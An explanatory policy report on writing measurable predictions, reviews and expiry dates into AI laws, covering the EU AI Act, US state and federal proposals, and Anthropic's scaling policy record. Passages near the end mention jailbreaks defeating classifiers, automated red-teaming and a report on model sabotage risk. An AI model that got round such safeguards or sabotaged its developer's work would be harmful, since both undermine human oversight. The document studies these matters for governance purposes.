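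Clemens and Strain argue that a strict plan pushes researchers towards short-term effects, though a policy's long-term effects usually matter more. They also wanted some room to respond to events, such as states changing their policies after the plan was public. So they reported one set of estimates that followed the original plan exactly and another with a few adjustments, all of kinds they had mentioned in advance. The two sets were very similar, so the adjustments did not produce the result. A reviewer of an AI law could do the same, reporting the planned comparison first and then, separately, a version with any changes that new technology had made necessary.

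None of this settled the dispute. Neumark conceded in his December 2022 lecture slides, *What Can We Conclude from the Evidence on Minimum Wages and Employment?*, that economists still hadn't answered the question. Neumark and Shirley (2021) found in *Myth or Measurement* that economists don't even agree on what the existing studies show as a whole.

One reason is that the two sides disagree about which places make a fair comparison. *Credible research designs for minimum wage studies*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argues that comparing states that raise their minimum wages with states that don't can be misleading, because their employment trends tend to differ anyway. It criticises an earlier study by Neumark and colleagues on these grounds. A plan prevents economists from switching comparison groups when they dislike the answer, but it doesn't make the original group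 a good choice. Each side could register its preferred method, follow it and reach its usual conclusion. A plan would do more to settle an argument if both sides had agreed to it beforehand, which is roughly what the journal had hoped for in the 1990s.

The researchers in these studies also committed mainly to a method. They specified how they would measure job losses, but not how many they expected or what level would mean the policy had failed. A law that predicts its own effect would need to state both the method and the number.

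### Can experts predict the results of a policy trial?

Some researchers now collect forecasts of study results before anyone knows the results. BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results* describes plans for a website to do this, the Social Science Prediction Platform. BITSS, a research transparency initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the project because policymakers often rely on expert forecasts but nobody had been collecting them systematically.

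DellaVigna and Vivalt, the economists who led the project, have since checked the forecasts in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025). The paper covers all 100 projects posted on the platform between 2020 and 2024, with 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast for a study was still quite a good guide to its result. In an invented example, forecasters might expect one job training scheme to raise employment by 10 points and another by 4, when the true effects are 6 and 2. Both forecasts are too high, but the scheme expected to do better does.

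US agencies have also tended to overestimate the benefits of their rules, and the White House's budget office suspected them of favouring their own plans. Most people who forecast the results of someone else's study have no such motive, yet they overestimate too. Ordinary optimism may therefore explain some of the agencies' error, and having an outside body make the forecasts might not remove it.

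DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A small group did well across many studies. For a legislature, this suggests averaging many independent forecasts, including some from people with good track records, and giving little weight to how certain an expert sounds. But the forecasts on the platform were about research studies, and people may be worse at predicting the effects of a national law on a technology that is still changing.

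### Applying this to a law

A legislature could easily register a prediction, since a law has a public text and a date. Other features of preregistration would be harder to reproduce.

Unlike a researcher studying a minimum wage, a regulator can change how a rule works while the evidence is coming in. The invented reporting rule came with a prediction that developers would report 80 percent of critical incidents on time. If the regulator issued guidance that narrowed the meaning of "critical", the percentage could rise without any improvement in reporting. The plan would need to set a definition for the review and keep it even if the legal definition changed later. Two auditors working separately should then be able to count the same incidents and get the same total, as in Olken's test.

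The regulator also has a stake in the review's result. Researchers have a stake in their own results, because striking ones help their careers, but they rarely lose a programme over a bad one. Several researchers told Ofosu and Posner that they had used a pre-analysis plan to protect themselves from a partner, such as a government or a donor, who wanted a particular answer. An auditor could use a plan to resist the same pressure from a ministry or an AI company, provided that the ministry or company hadn't written it.

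A more serious problem is that a law binding every frontier AI developer from the same day would leave no control group. The heart disease trials compared patients who received a treatment with patients who did not. Neumark and Yen had many cities to study, and could register a plan partly because they could safely expect more places to raise their minimum wages soon.

The reviewer would then have to rely on an estimated counterfactual, like the 30 percent in the invented rule. Writing the estimate down beforehand prevents the reviewer from picking a more convenient one later. DellaVigna and Vivalt could check their forecasters against the results of completed studies, but nobody will be able to check the 30 percent that way. The legislature would therefore have to publish the reasoning behind the estimate and let critics challenge it before the law took effect.

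## Which AI laws already contain predictions, review dates or expiry dates?

None of the eight laws, codes and proposals in this table includes a measurable prediction of its own effects. Most set a date for some kind of review, and three American proposals would expire.

| Law or proposal | Prediction | Date | Reviewer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None with a date | Yearly for two lists; 2028, 2029 and 2031 for wider reviews | European Commission | Commission proposes changes "if necessary"; the Act stays in force |
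| EU Code of Practice | Each company forecasts its own models' capabilities | Review of the Code at least every two years; none for checking forecasts | EU's AI Office, for the Code as a whole | None for a wrong forecast |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Estimated savings, in background papers only | New start dates in 2027 and 2028 | None of its own | Duties begin even if standards are late |
| California SB 53 | None with a date | Yearly from 2027 | State technology department, for definitions only | Recommendations to the legislature |
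| New York RAISE Act | None with a date | Yearly reports | New office in the state's financial regulator | None set |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | None with a date | Seven years | Energy Department reports to Congress | Programme ends unless Congress renews it |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Companies describe expected benefits and risks | Two years per waiver, 12 for the programme | White House science office | Waiver ends unless renewed |
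| ARI blueprint | None with a date | Nine years | Government Accountability Office, among others | Whole scheme ends unless Congress renews it |

### The European Union's review calendar

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts extra duties on others that it classes as high-risk. An employer generally may not use AI to read workers' emotions, for example, and software that scans job applications is high-risk. Article 112 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, reproduces online, requires the European Commission to carry out a series of reviews:

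- **Every year**, whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses.
- **By 2 August 2028**, whether the high-risk list needs whole new areas, whether supervision works, and whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has enough power and staff.
- **By 2 August 2029**, the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.
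- **By 2 August 2031**, how enforcement has gone.

The Commission must repeat several of these reviews every three or four years. It proposed the Act and enforces parts of it, so it will partly be judging its own work, although it must take into account the findings of the European Parliament, national governments and other bodies.

Some of the reports must include figures, such as how many companies have entered the market since the Act began to apply and how many of them are small. But Article 112 doesn't include a forecast for these figures. If the Commission reported that 400 companies had entered by 2028, readers couldn't tell from the article whether that was more or fewer than the EU expected.

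Adding a ban takes a new law, but the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses itself unless Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. That power lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal in time. Under an ordinary sunset clause, the power would end unless lawmakers acted to renew it.

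### What the first review used as evidence

The first yearly review was due in August 2025, but the Commission missed that deadline, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026 and came out two days later. In it, the Commission proposed no immediate change to the high-risk list and judged that it was too early to assess the bans, with one exception.

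The Commission used three kinds of evidence, including answers from member states and a public consultation. Most member states saw no need for changes and said they had little experience to go on. The consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10 percent of respondents wanted new bans, and around 20 percent wanted a longer high-risk list or asked whether it needed new areas. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so it probably overstated how many were.

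The third source was a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. Commission staff sorted them by whether the Act covered them:

- Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.
- About 10 percent involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which the Act covers separately.
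- Around 30 percent, or roughly 1,100, needed a closer look. About two-thirds of these raised questions about the bans, and the rest about the high-risk list.

The remainder were hypothetical, or involved things like unlabelled deepfakes, which the Act's transparency rules address.

The database collects incidents automatically, mostly from news reports around the world, and the European Commission acknowledged that the summaries were often too short to tell whether the Act applied. The Commission used the database to look for kinds of harm that the lists had missed, not to measure whether the Act was reducing harm. It would be a poor measure of that, because a count of news stories also rises when journalists become more interested in AI.

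All this evidence was old by the time the report appeared. The incident data ended in May 2025, the meetings with member states took place in May and June, and the consultation closed on 18 July. The Commission had gathered nearly everything before the original deadline but published its conclusions about ten months later. The next yearly review was also due in 2026.

The Commission sometimes asked for evidence that could not yet exist. Several respondents wanted a ban on using AI to read migrants' emotions, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were too weak to protect people, but those rules had not started to apply. Waiting was reasonable, but the lack of evidence did not show that the existing classification was right.

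The review did find one gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers banned such systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act adopted in June 2026. The Council had already backed such a ban on 13 March, two months before the report came out, so public pressure was probably more important than the review. The Commission's work may still have helped, because according to Bertuzzi, it had written to a member of the European Parliament by 11 March that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

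### Should duties begin on a date or when standards are ready?

The AI Act originally required companies to meet most of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. This date depended on European standards bodies writing technical standards on time to show companies how to comply, and on member states appointing authorities on time to enforce the rules. Both the standards and the appointments were late.

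Much else under the EU AI Act also ran late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint their authorities, but several still hadn't a year later. Guidance on reporting serious incidents was also due in August 2025, but the Commission only began consulting on a draft in late September.

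Under the Act, the high-risk duties would have begun even if the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through the Omnibus. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available, the duties would start six months later for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and education, and 12 months later for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. If the guidance never came, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

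*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, summarises the responses to the delay. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to start only once the standards were ready, because small firms need the standards to know how to comply. Without them, a small firm may have to guess what a vague duty requires, while a large one can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret it. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. The consumer group BEUC and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, opposed any delay, which would leave people without the protections for longer.

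The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Its *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, companies would have had only six or twelve months' notice of when their duties began. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, also asked for fixed dates.

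They chose 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the same dates that the Commission had proposed as final deadlines. The fixed dates therefore ruled out an earlier start but left the latest possible start unchanged. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards for listed uses were ready, the duties would have begun on 1 July under its plan, five months earlier than they now will. If it had confirmed this after 2 June 2027, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 under either plan.

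Lawmakers may have given up little by ruling out an early start, because the standards were so late. They also avoided a dispute over when guidance was good enough, which companies wanting more time would have had reason to prolong. But the new dates again depend on standards arriving on time. The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time" but sets no consequence if it doesn't. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and postponing again. Having seen one postponement, some companies may delay preparing in the hope of another.

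The Omnibus, which made the first postponement, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would otherwise have begun.

It also did not change the dates in Article 112. Under the Act's original timetable, the review due by August 2028 would have come two years after the duties began for listed uses and one year after they began for products. The Commission will now have eight months of experience with the duties for listed uses and none with those for products. If the review date had been set as a fixed period after the duties start, it would have been postponed along with them.

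### Predicted savings that no longer match the law

The Commission estimated the AI Act's costs and the Omnibus's savings only in supporting documents. It originally put a company's maximum compliance cost and administrative burden at €10,000. Niestadt reports that in 2025 the Commission conceded that several of its cost estimates might be too low. This emerged without a formal review, but the high-risk duties had not begun, so the Commission was still relying on estimates rather than measured costs.

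The Commission predicted that the Omnibus would save up to €429.5 million a year. Just over half would come from removing the Act's requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI well enough. Under the proposal, the Commission and member states would instead have a duty to encourage such training. Delaying the high-risk duties would save companies another €68 million to €204 million.

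Lawmakers then kept a training duty for companies but weakened it. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Some of the predicted €429.5 million saving may remain, but a reviewer who compared that figure with the actual savings would be checking a prediction about a different law. A legislature that writes a prediction into a bill needs to revise the figure whenever an amendment changes what the bill does.

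The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the Omnibus, arguing that the changes were technical. Some disagreed, and delaying the main duties by more than a year seems a large enough change to need one.

### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

In the table, only companies make regular, dated predictions about AI itself. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI at the Commission's request. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to adopt a framework for managing severe risks.

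As part of this framework, the company divides risks into tiers. Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the company to estimate, for each of these risks, when it can reasonably foresee having a model above the highest tier that any of its models has already reached.

Suppose a company ranks its models in three tiers by how much they could help someone make biological weapons, and its most capable model is in the second. It must estimate when it will have a model in the third. It could give a range, such as mid-2027 to late 2028, or probabilities, such as 30 percent by the end of 2027 and 70 percent by the end of 2028. It must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, with a separate section for these estimates.

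This supplies the date that if-then commitments usually leave out. With it, the regulator can estimate how long there is to prepare and ask whether the safeguards for the next tier will be ready by then.

The Code lets companies draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Joint forecasts might be more accurate, since averaging tends to cancel out individual errors. But a company is supposed to make predictions about its own models, and an industry average could be badly wrong for a developer a year ahead of or behind its rivals. A company could start from the average and explain why it expects to be earlier or later.

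Measure 1.1 doesn't require anyone to compare the estimates with what happened, but the AI Office could do so because companies must notify it of their frameworks. Whenever a company updates its framework, it must also record the date, what it changed and why, so the AI Office could recover the original forecast even after several revisions. Readers of a clinical trial registry can similarly see when researchers changed their main outcome.

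Scoring the forecasts would still be difficult. Each company defines its own tiers and assesses its own models, so it could make a wrong forecast look right by moving the boundary between tiers. An outside evaluator would need to apply the definition the company used when it made the forecast. The public could rarely do this, because companies only have to publish a summary of their framework, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also asks the AI Office to treat information about a company's future plans as subject to change, which is fair but makes a missed forecast easier to dismiss.

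The AI Office may also have lacked the staff. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the work on its safety chapter warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. It could score the companies' forecasts and learn which developers' forecasts tend to be too early or too late.

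The same experts pointed to an unstated prediction in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced, and so subject to the strictest duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Lawmakers in effect assumed that this threshold would keep identifying the most advanced models, without saying for how long. Only a handful of models had passed it when the Act was adopted. The experts cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies. The Commission can raise the threshold, and it would have known when to do so if lawmakers had stated how many models they expected to exceed it each year.

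The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The experts had wanted regular reviews, and emergency updates in rare cases.

### Yearly reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 has a similar threshold, set ten times higher at 10²⁶ operations, but it requires regular reviews. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report to the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, though legislators don't have to act on the advice. The review includes the definition that limits the law's heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

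This should help keep the law aimed at the right companies, but it won't show whether the law makes them safer, which the department is not required to study.

Some of the data for such a study will exist. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that developers and the public have reported, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. But to check a prediction that developers would report 80 percent of known incidents on time, a reviewer would also need a list of the incidents that developers had failed to report. Whistleblowers, journalists and outside researchers might supply part of that list.

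New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December 2025. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. A reviewer may not be able to tell which deadline works better by comparing the two states, because the same few frontier AI companies have to follow both laws and will probably adopt one procedure that meets the stricter deadline.

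*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with the EU Code and two sets of voluntary commitments. Four duties for developers kept recurring: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The first often includes regular updates, but a company that updates its safety plan is reviewing its own conduct and may learn nothing about whether the law is useful. The outside evaluations that Illinois lawmakers required in 2026 have the same limitation, because an evaluator could find that every developer was complying with a law that had no effect on the risk.

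### Expiry dates in federal proposals

Expiry dates are more common in proposals for federal law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within about a year after the bill became law, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based partly on the test results, and then update it every year.

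The bill largely fits Gersen's case for temporary laws because it pairs an expiry date with a plan to learn something, which the US assault weapons ban only partly had. But the senators did not say what test results would justify ending the programme, so a future Congress could cite a run of safe results as proof either that the tests were unnecessary or that they were working.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced the same month, would put time limits on exemptions from rules. An AI company could ask the White House science office to arrange a waiver from a federal regulation that was holding back its product. The waiver would last two years, with renewals for up to ten years in total, and the programme would end after 12 years. The company would have to seek each renewal itself, or follow the original regulation again when the waiver expired.

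Applicants would also have to describe the waiver's expected benefits and possible risks. These descriptions could serve as effect predictions if the office required numbers and dates. A company might predict that its product would cause no more than two injuries per 10,000 users during the waiver, and officials could compare that with the recorded injury rate at renewal. As introduced, the bill would allow much vaguer answers, and a company seeking an exemption has a reason to play down the risks.

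In 2025 Congress also debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, but dropped it.

The most detailed expiry plan is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It proposes binding federal safety standards for a handful of large developers, with government inspections and confidential reports on how far AI has automated the companies' own research. All of this would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In the later years, reviewers would study how well each part was working, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would examine every part before the expiry date.

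This timing would give Congress recent evidence when it had to decide, whereas the official study of the assault weapons ban came years too early. An outside auditor would also have less at stake than an agency reviewing its own programme. But ARI does not propose a measure of success for the reviews, and the scheme would still expire after a favourable review if Congress failed to vote.

Because nine years is a long time in AI, the regulator would update the standards regularly in the meantime. It could tighten them or add new kinds of risk, but could not lower the level of protection or drop a risk from the list. A standard that turned out to be pointless might therefore be hard to remove until the ninth year, when the standards would all expire unless Congress renewed them. Companies that dislike one part of the scheme would then have a reason to oppose renewing any of it.

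The plan would at least leave state laws in place. Developers could satisfy a state requirement by meeting an equally strict federal one, and states could still set stricter ones. If the federal scheme lapsed, developers would still have to follow laws like California's, so people would lose less protection than if Congress had overridden the states.

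## How have the dated promises of frontier AI companies fared?

AI companies have set themselves earlier deadlines than legislators have, so several of their promises have already come due. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-documented record. It adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since published every version and some reviews of its own performance. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have followed.

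### The first year

The 2023 policy was a set of if-then commitments, with the safeguards grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its promise to pause training if those safeguards weren't ready was a little indirect. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

In October 2024 Anthropic widened an escape clause in its safety policy that had covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The company could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

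The policy required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, though it didn't predict when those capabilities would arrive. The tests had to give early warning, with a safety buffer of six times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give warning by 100. Designing such a test requires predicting how much more capable a model will become with six times the effective compute.

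In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year. The review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, lists four shortfalls:

- The latest round of tests finished three days late.
- Anthropic had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step, so they may have underestimated what it could do.
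- The tests in one domain were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval from three months to six, arguing that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. A three-day overrun is a weak reason for adding three months, though the concern about rushing may well be fair, and US agencies made a similar complaint to GAO about yearly reviews. Anthropic set the deadline, missed it and then extended it, and nobody outside the company could refuse the extension.

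The review of the buffer was more useful. Anthropic admitted that existing techniques could not produce confident predictions of this kind, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It rewrote the policy to say this and to add that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The original policy had depended on a forecast that nobody knew how to make, and Anthropic found this out within about a year because it had to check.

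### Safeguards activated without proof of danger

The ASL-3 safeguards were meant to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to prevent theft of the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the people the company had to guard against. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company had to meet it, though Anthropic called it a minor revision.

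Later that month Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its new model was low, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This account comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, and later led the rewrite of the policy. He writes in a personal capacity, but he is defending his own work and his employer's decision.

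Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. He describes a "grey zone" where a company can't show that its model is safe, but can't convince others that it is dangerous either. For example, a model might help novices with some steps of making a weapon but not others. A cautious company would then add safeguards, as Anthropic did. If the company also stopped developing new models, it would need strong evidence of danger to persuade governments and rivals to stop too, and that evidence might take years to appear. Karnofsky expects people would think the company was raising a false alarm.

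### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer implied that Anthropic would pause. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards but separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry.

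Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Karnofsky also thinks the threat of a pause made it harder to assess risk honestly. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, which would have hurt the company badly. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

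Karnofsky's testimony reflects badly on his employer, which lends it some credibility even though he wanted the pause gone. Anthropic's own statements also suggest how hard the judgements had become. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this ability was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It didn't rely on that judgement alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

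Karnofsky does credit the old policy with some successes. He believes that without it, Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving help that their developer has tried to block. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy created pressure for them. Deploying them required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment made it clear to all of them that this mattered.

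The written record helped too. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Supporters of written predictions hope for this kind of discipline, and in this case it didn't depend on the threat of a pause.

Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led the company to hire and build more, but also to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, perhaps instead of making many duller improvements. The next security standard, which people generally took to mean resisting government-backed hackers, seemed so hard to meet that it created little urgency.

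He concludes from this that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner trying for a personal record will do better than one trying for a world record. He would rely on milder consequences for failure, such as public embarrassment, annoyed executives and worse performance reviews.

### The argument over dropping it

The first complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. The commenter had long argued that Anthropic could not meet its future security standard and would have to change it, and says that employees dismissed this. Karnofsky writes in the post that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that many people thought it was a firm commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

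The commenter also doubts the success against jailbreaks, estimating that about ten hours of work can still defeat any model's protections. That would be a small obstacle for anyone spending months on a weapon. The commenter admits spending only about five hours on the question. Karnofsky is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that nothing in the new policy would stop Anthropic from releasing a finished model. He points out that Anthropic promises to make a "strong argument" for safety in certain situations but also decides whether the argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is strong. He also worries that a company with no commitment to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability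 to do so.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-minus, the best mark for any company, but one expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

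Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause later, or drop the promise and explain why. The second would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They prefer the third, partly because they already thought a pause unlikely. But they think the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and they worry that rivals will copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting that came with it.

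Both Karnofsky and some of his critics doubted that Anthropic would have kept the promise, but they disagree about whether it was still useful. If, for example, it raised the chance of Anthropic stopping before a disaster from 5 percent to 15 percent, the company would still probably have broken the promise, but the extra 10 points could matter a great deal. If the promise also biased every risk assessment in the meantime, it could have done more harm than good, and nobody has measured either effect.

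Unlike this promise, a law could also bind a company's rivals, at least within one country. That would weaken the argument about collective action. But the pressure on risk assessment would remain if the companies still did the testing and a bad result still stopped their work.

### Grading the Roadmap

Version 3.0 replaced the threat of a pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but says the company will "openly grade" itself against them. The table covers the seven goals that Anthropic had completed or retired by December 2026, using the archive in its *Previous goals* (2026). Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

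| Goal | Date set | Target date | Stated confidence | Result, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 19 February | 1 April | High | Finished 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 19 February | 1 July | None given | Met |
| List what a workplace with extreme security would need and cost | 2 April | 15 May, later 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved" after the delay |
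| Build a prototype that can prove which model produced an answer | 2 April | 30 September | None given | Met |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 October |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired 19 October, partly done |

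Anthropic met five of the seven goals by their original dates, ignoring a possible day's delay on the first. It met one more after moving the date and abandoned part of the other. That is a much better rate than British departments achieved with their overdue reviews. But Anthropic chose goals that the people responsible thought they could reach, and gave itself less than a year for each.

The jailbreak goal has the best evidence. Anthropic already paid outsiders through a bug bounty programme to find ways round its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. In February it set out to develop an internal method that did at least as well as all those people together, and said it would judge this by comparing the two sets of findings. By October it had tested an automated system on eight questions from the programme, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human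 submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the humans.

This is close to preregistration, but Anthropic's February text did not specify which questions to use or how to score the answers. The comparison covered only biological weapons, and when Anthropic announced the result, it had not yet published enough detail for outsiders to check the scoring.

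The security project shows why the archive is useful. Anthropic wanted to work out what its offices and computer systems would look like under extreme precautions, including isolated networks. Ten days before the May deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said it now doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. The change of priorities was reasonable, but someone who saw only the September version would think Anthropic had met its goal on time, unaware of the four-and-a-half-month extension. Even with the extra time, the company had done little of the planned work on physical security.

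The worst result was on the goal for Claude's constitution, a public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company planned to check samples of its training data against the constitution, test its models' behaviour using research on their inner workings, and thoroughly challenge its own arguments that they were safe. It did test the models, and evidence about their inner workings appears in all its recent reports on new models. It challenged its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

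Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in the research on inner workings and high confidence in the rest of the behaviour testing. It achieved the research goal but fell short on part of the testing. One case doesn't show that its confidence ratings are unreliable. Even many cases might not show whether they are reliable, because the company states its confidence in words, and readers can't tell whether "moderate" means 55 percent or 80. If "high" meant 90 percent, readers could eventually check whether about nine in ten such goals succeeded.

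Anthropic had also revised this goal in July. It originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the version it used internally. Under the new text, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. The company described this as a clarification, but the change gave it more time.

Nearly all the goals are delivery targets. Anthropic promised to write reports, build prototypes and publish proposals, but did not predict how much this work would reduce successful jailbreaks or attempted thefts. The jailbreak goal did concern performance, but that of the company's testing rather than its defences. Better testing makes users safer only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds.

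Some goals are also hard to fail, because the company can meet them by saying that it has decided not to act. After finishing the report on customer data, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a further goal or announce that it would not, and it chose the announcement. One of the five goals still open on 5 December is to publish proposals on controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has decided against doing so.

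The company grades all of this itself. The policy requires it to discuss any goals it missed or changed in its regular Risk Reports, and to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures. That reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so no outsider has to judge whether "broadly achieved" fairly described the security project.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on AI automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. In August, Mowshowitz admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong to doubt the Risk Reports, since the company was disclosing alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

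### The forecast of automated research

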